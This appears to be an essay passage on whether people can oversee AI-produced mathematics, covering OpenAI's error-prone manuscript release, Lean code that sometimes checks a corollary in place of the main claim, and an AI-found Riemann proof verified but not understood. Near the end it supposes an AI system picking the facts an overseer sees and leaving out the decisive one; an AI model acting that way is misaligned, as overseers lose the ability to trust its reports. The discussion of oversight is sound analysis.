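OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even at one week per manuscript, a referee would need almost 14 years to review them all.

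OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

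That makes 17 manuscripts, or about 2%, but the true share with errors could be much higher because people have had little time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries mainly about the proofs no computer has checked, which are more than half of the total.

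AI-written proofs are also hard to referee because they go wrong in unfamiliar ways. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University helped run an earlier test of AI systems on research problems. He says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that nobody who knew the terminology would make some of the mistakes. Referees normally take fluent use of technical terms as a sign of understanding, which can mislead them when an AI wrote the proof.

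Some of the October manuscripts are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight out. Others had a better impression. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

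A few mathematicians are already using the results. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, spared him several technical complications. But he doubts that anyone understands the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article. Nobody had finished checking it either. If Kim builds on the proof and it is wrong, his own work may fail too, as did the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error.

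Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. This would help overseers in particular, because a mathematician who sees only the successes can't tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model, or which of its proofs to trust least. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the whole release and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

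### What does a checked proof leave to people?

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. This is close to ideal oversight, because the checking program's accuracy doesn't depend on how long the proof is or how convincing it sounds. People still have to decide whether the computer has checked the right thing.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, says that around 45% of papers have some Lean code, but the code doesn't always check the main result. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have any doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its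 code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume it did.

The code can also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the paper's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem probably holds, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why the checked proof works may be studying the wrong argument.

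When a theorem is clearly stated, a person may have very little left to do to verify its proof. skybrian-links, a link blog, quotes a mathematician who refused to read a 12-page AI-written argument and asked for it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four hours later he had a file of 1,076 lines. He scanned it for anything that might damage his computer and confirmed that the theorem used only standard definitions and claimed what it was supposed to. Then he ran the check. This took him less than five minutes, and he did not have to follow the proof.

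The grid engineer could benefit in the same way. Suppose her system supplies a proof that its schedule will never overload a power line as long as demand stays below last summer's peak. The proof may run to a million lines, but she needs to read only the statement of what it proves. If she expects a hotter summer to push demand above that peak, she can reject the schedule even though the proof is valid. The check narrows the gap just as learning would, but it does so by reducing what she needs to know rather than by teaching her anything.

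But somebody has to write that statement, and many things people want from a schedule are hard to state exactly. A computer can check that a line stays below its limit, if the model of the grid is right, but it can't check that a schedule is fair to the crews or that a hospital has had enough warning.

People also have to decide whether a result matters, because a correct proof can't show whether its question was worth asking. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with them.

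### Verified, but not yet understood

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI system Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

Lean's users began checking at once. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four steps:

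1. Check that the statement is right. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. Run the code. Dozens of people did so without errors.
3. Confirm that the code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools agreed that it does.
4. Check the logic with several programs written in different programming languages.

The last step guards against faults in Lean itself, which has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another. The communities declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release.

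None of these steps required anyone to understand why the proof works. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said his code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

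The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is writing a readable account with the help of several AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page draft from 22 November that derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates. The draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen further claims, proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for some of the steps.

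It is much too early to say that people can't understand the proof. Mathematicians often take months or years to absorb a major result written by a person. AI is also helping them catch up. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which someone reading a line per second would finish in 21 hours. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, but people can at least start to look for its main ideas. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, points out that the proof builds on structures that people created, so they have somewhere to start.

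Verification has come before understanding in the past, too. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to check a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, and simplified it without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). The checking helped people follow the argument. But a person had written that proof and could explain what he was trying to do.

How much an overseer needs to understand depends on what she is deciding. If she only has to decide whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the checks are enough. If she wants to know which other problems the method could solve, or why it fails on a similar one, she needs to know why it works.

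### What if AI speeds up AI research?

AI's ability to do AI research matters most for the pace of progress, because a system that helps build its successors could increase how much AI improves each year. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that methods from AI systems working as researchers outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers. Such comparisons are hard to make fair, because the people and the AI systems may get different amounts of time and computing power to test their ideas. The result also doesn't show whether the 28 people could have judged the AI's methods, as an overseer would have to.

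A reviewer of AI research has nothing as reliable as Lean. She can measure whether a new training method raises a test score more easily than she can tell whether it also gives the system a hidden fault. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Unlike a proof, which covers every case in its statement, tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could feed back into training. If tired reviewers approve bad work and developers train the next system on those approvals, that system will learn partly from the reviewers' mistakes.

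If AI does speed up AI research, the accelerating column in the table is the most relevant, and an overseer who is now catching up could soon fall behind. *Understanding AI* suggests that the Riemann proof may be an early sign of faster AI progress, or that skill at mathematics and coding may not carry over to much else. It adds that nobody knows which is right.

### How could people keep up, and what would it cost?

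An organisation could divide the learning among specialists. The grid company might have one engineer learn how its AI system handles heat and another how it handles equipment failures. Each would have less to learn and could study it in more depth. Mathematicians already specialise in this way, and the check of the Riemann proof relied on a few people who knew both Lean and number theory.

The drawback of dividing the subjects among specialists is that no one understands all of them. A schedule might be safe in hot weather and safe when a transformer fails, but not when a transformer fails in hot weather. Ten specialists' subjects form 45 pairs, so checking every combination could take up much of the time saved by specializing. The company also depends heavily on each specialist. If the only heat specialist leaves or learns one of the system's errors, her colleagues may miss problems with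 heat.

Another option is to teach people only what a decision depends on. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it published ten earlier mathematical results with a list of twelve main theorems and where the Lean code proves them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking that the code states the right theorems can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The engineer might similarly learn only which conditions could make this year's schedule cause a blackout.

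This saves the most time, but somebody has to know which facts the decision depends on. If the AI system picks those facts, it may leave out the one that would have changed her mind, and she might have no way to notice, which is the latent-knowledge objection. She would also learn only one answer at a time, so after five years she might know the critical conditions for five schedules and still be unable to find the ones for a sixth herself.

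Companies could also deploy new systems more slowly. OpenAI sent its proof about distances between points to outside mathematicians before announcing it in May, and they wrote a 19-page companion paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the $1 million prizes only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution.

Waiting helps less if development continues in the meantime. Suppose the company using the steadily improving system from the table keeps the old version for two years. The engineer's gap falls from 10 units to 4, but the developers add 10 units in that time. Her gap therefore jumps to 14 when the new version arrives, the same as it would have been without the delay. She has overseen the old version better for two years, but she is no closer to understanding the new one. To make a lasting difference, the developers would also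 have to slow down, or let her study the new version before anyone relies on it.

Delay also postpones the system's benefits. The grid company would keep using worse schedules, and Kim would still be working around the complications that the Hodge result removed. If only one company waits, it may lose business to those that don't.

A delay that keeps the work secret can even slow learning. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another prize problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics, but it did not release the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. Waiting could keep a wrong proof from spreading, but until the committee finishes, almost nobody else can check the proof or learn from it.
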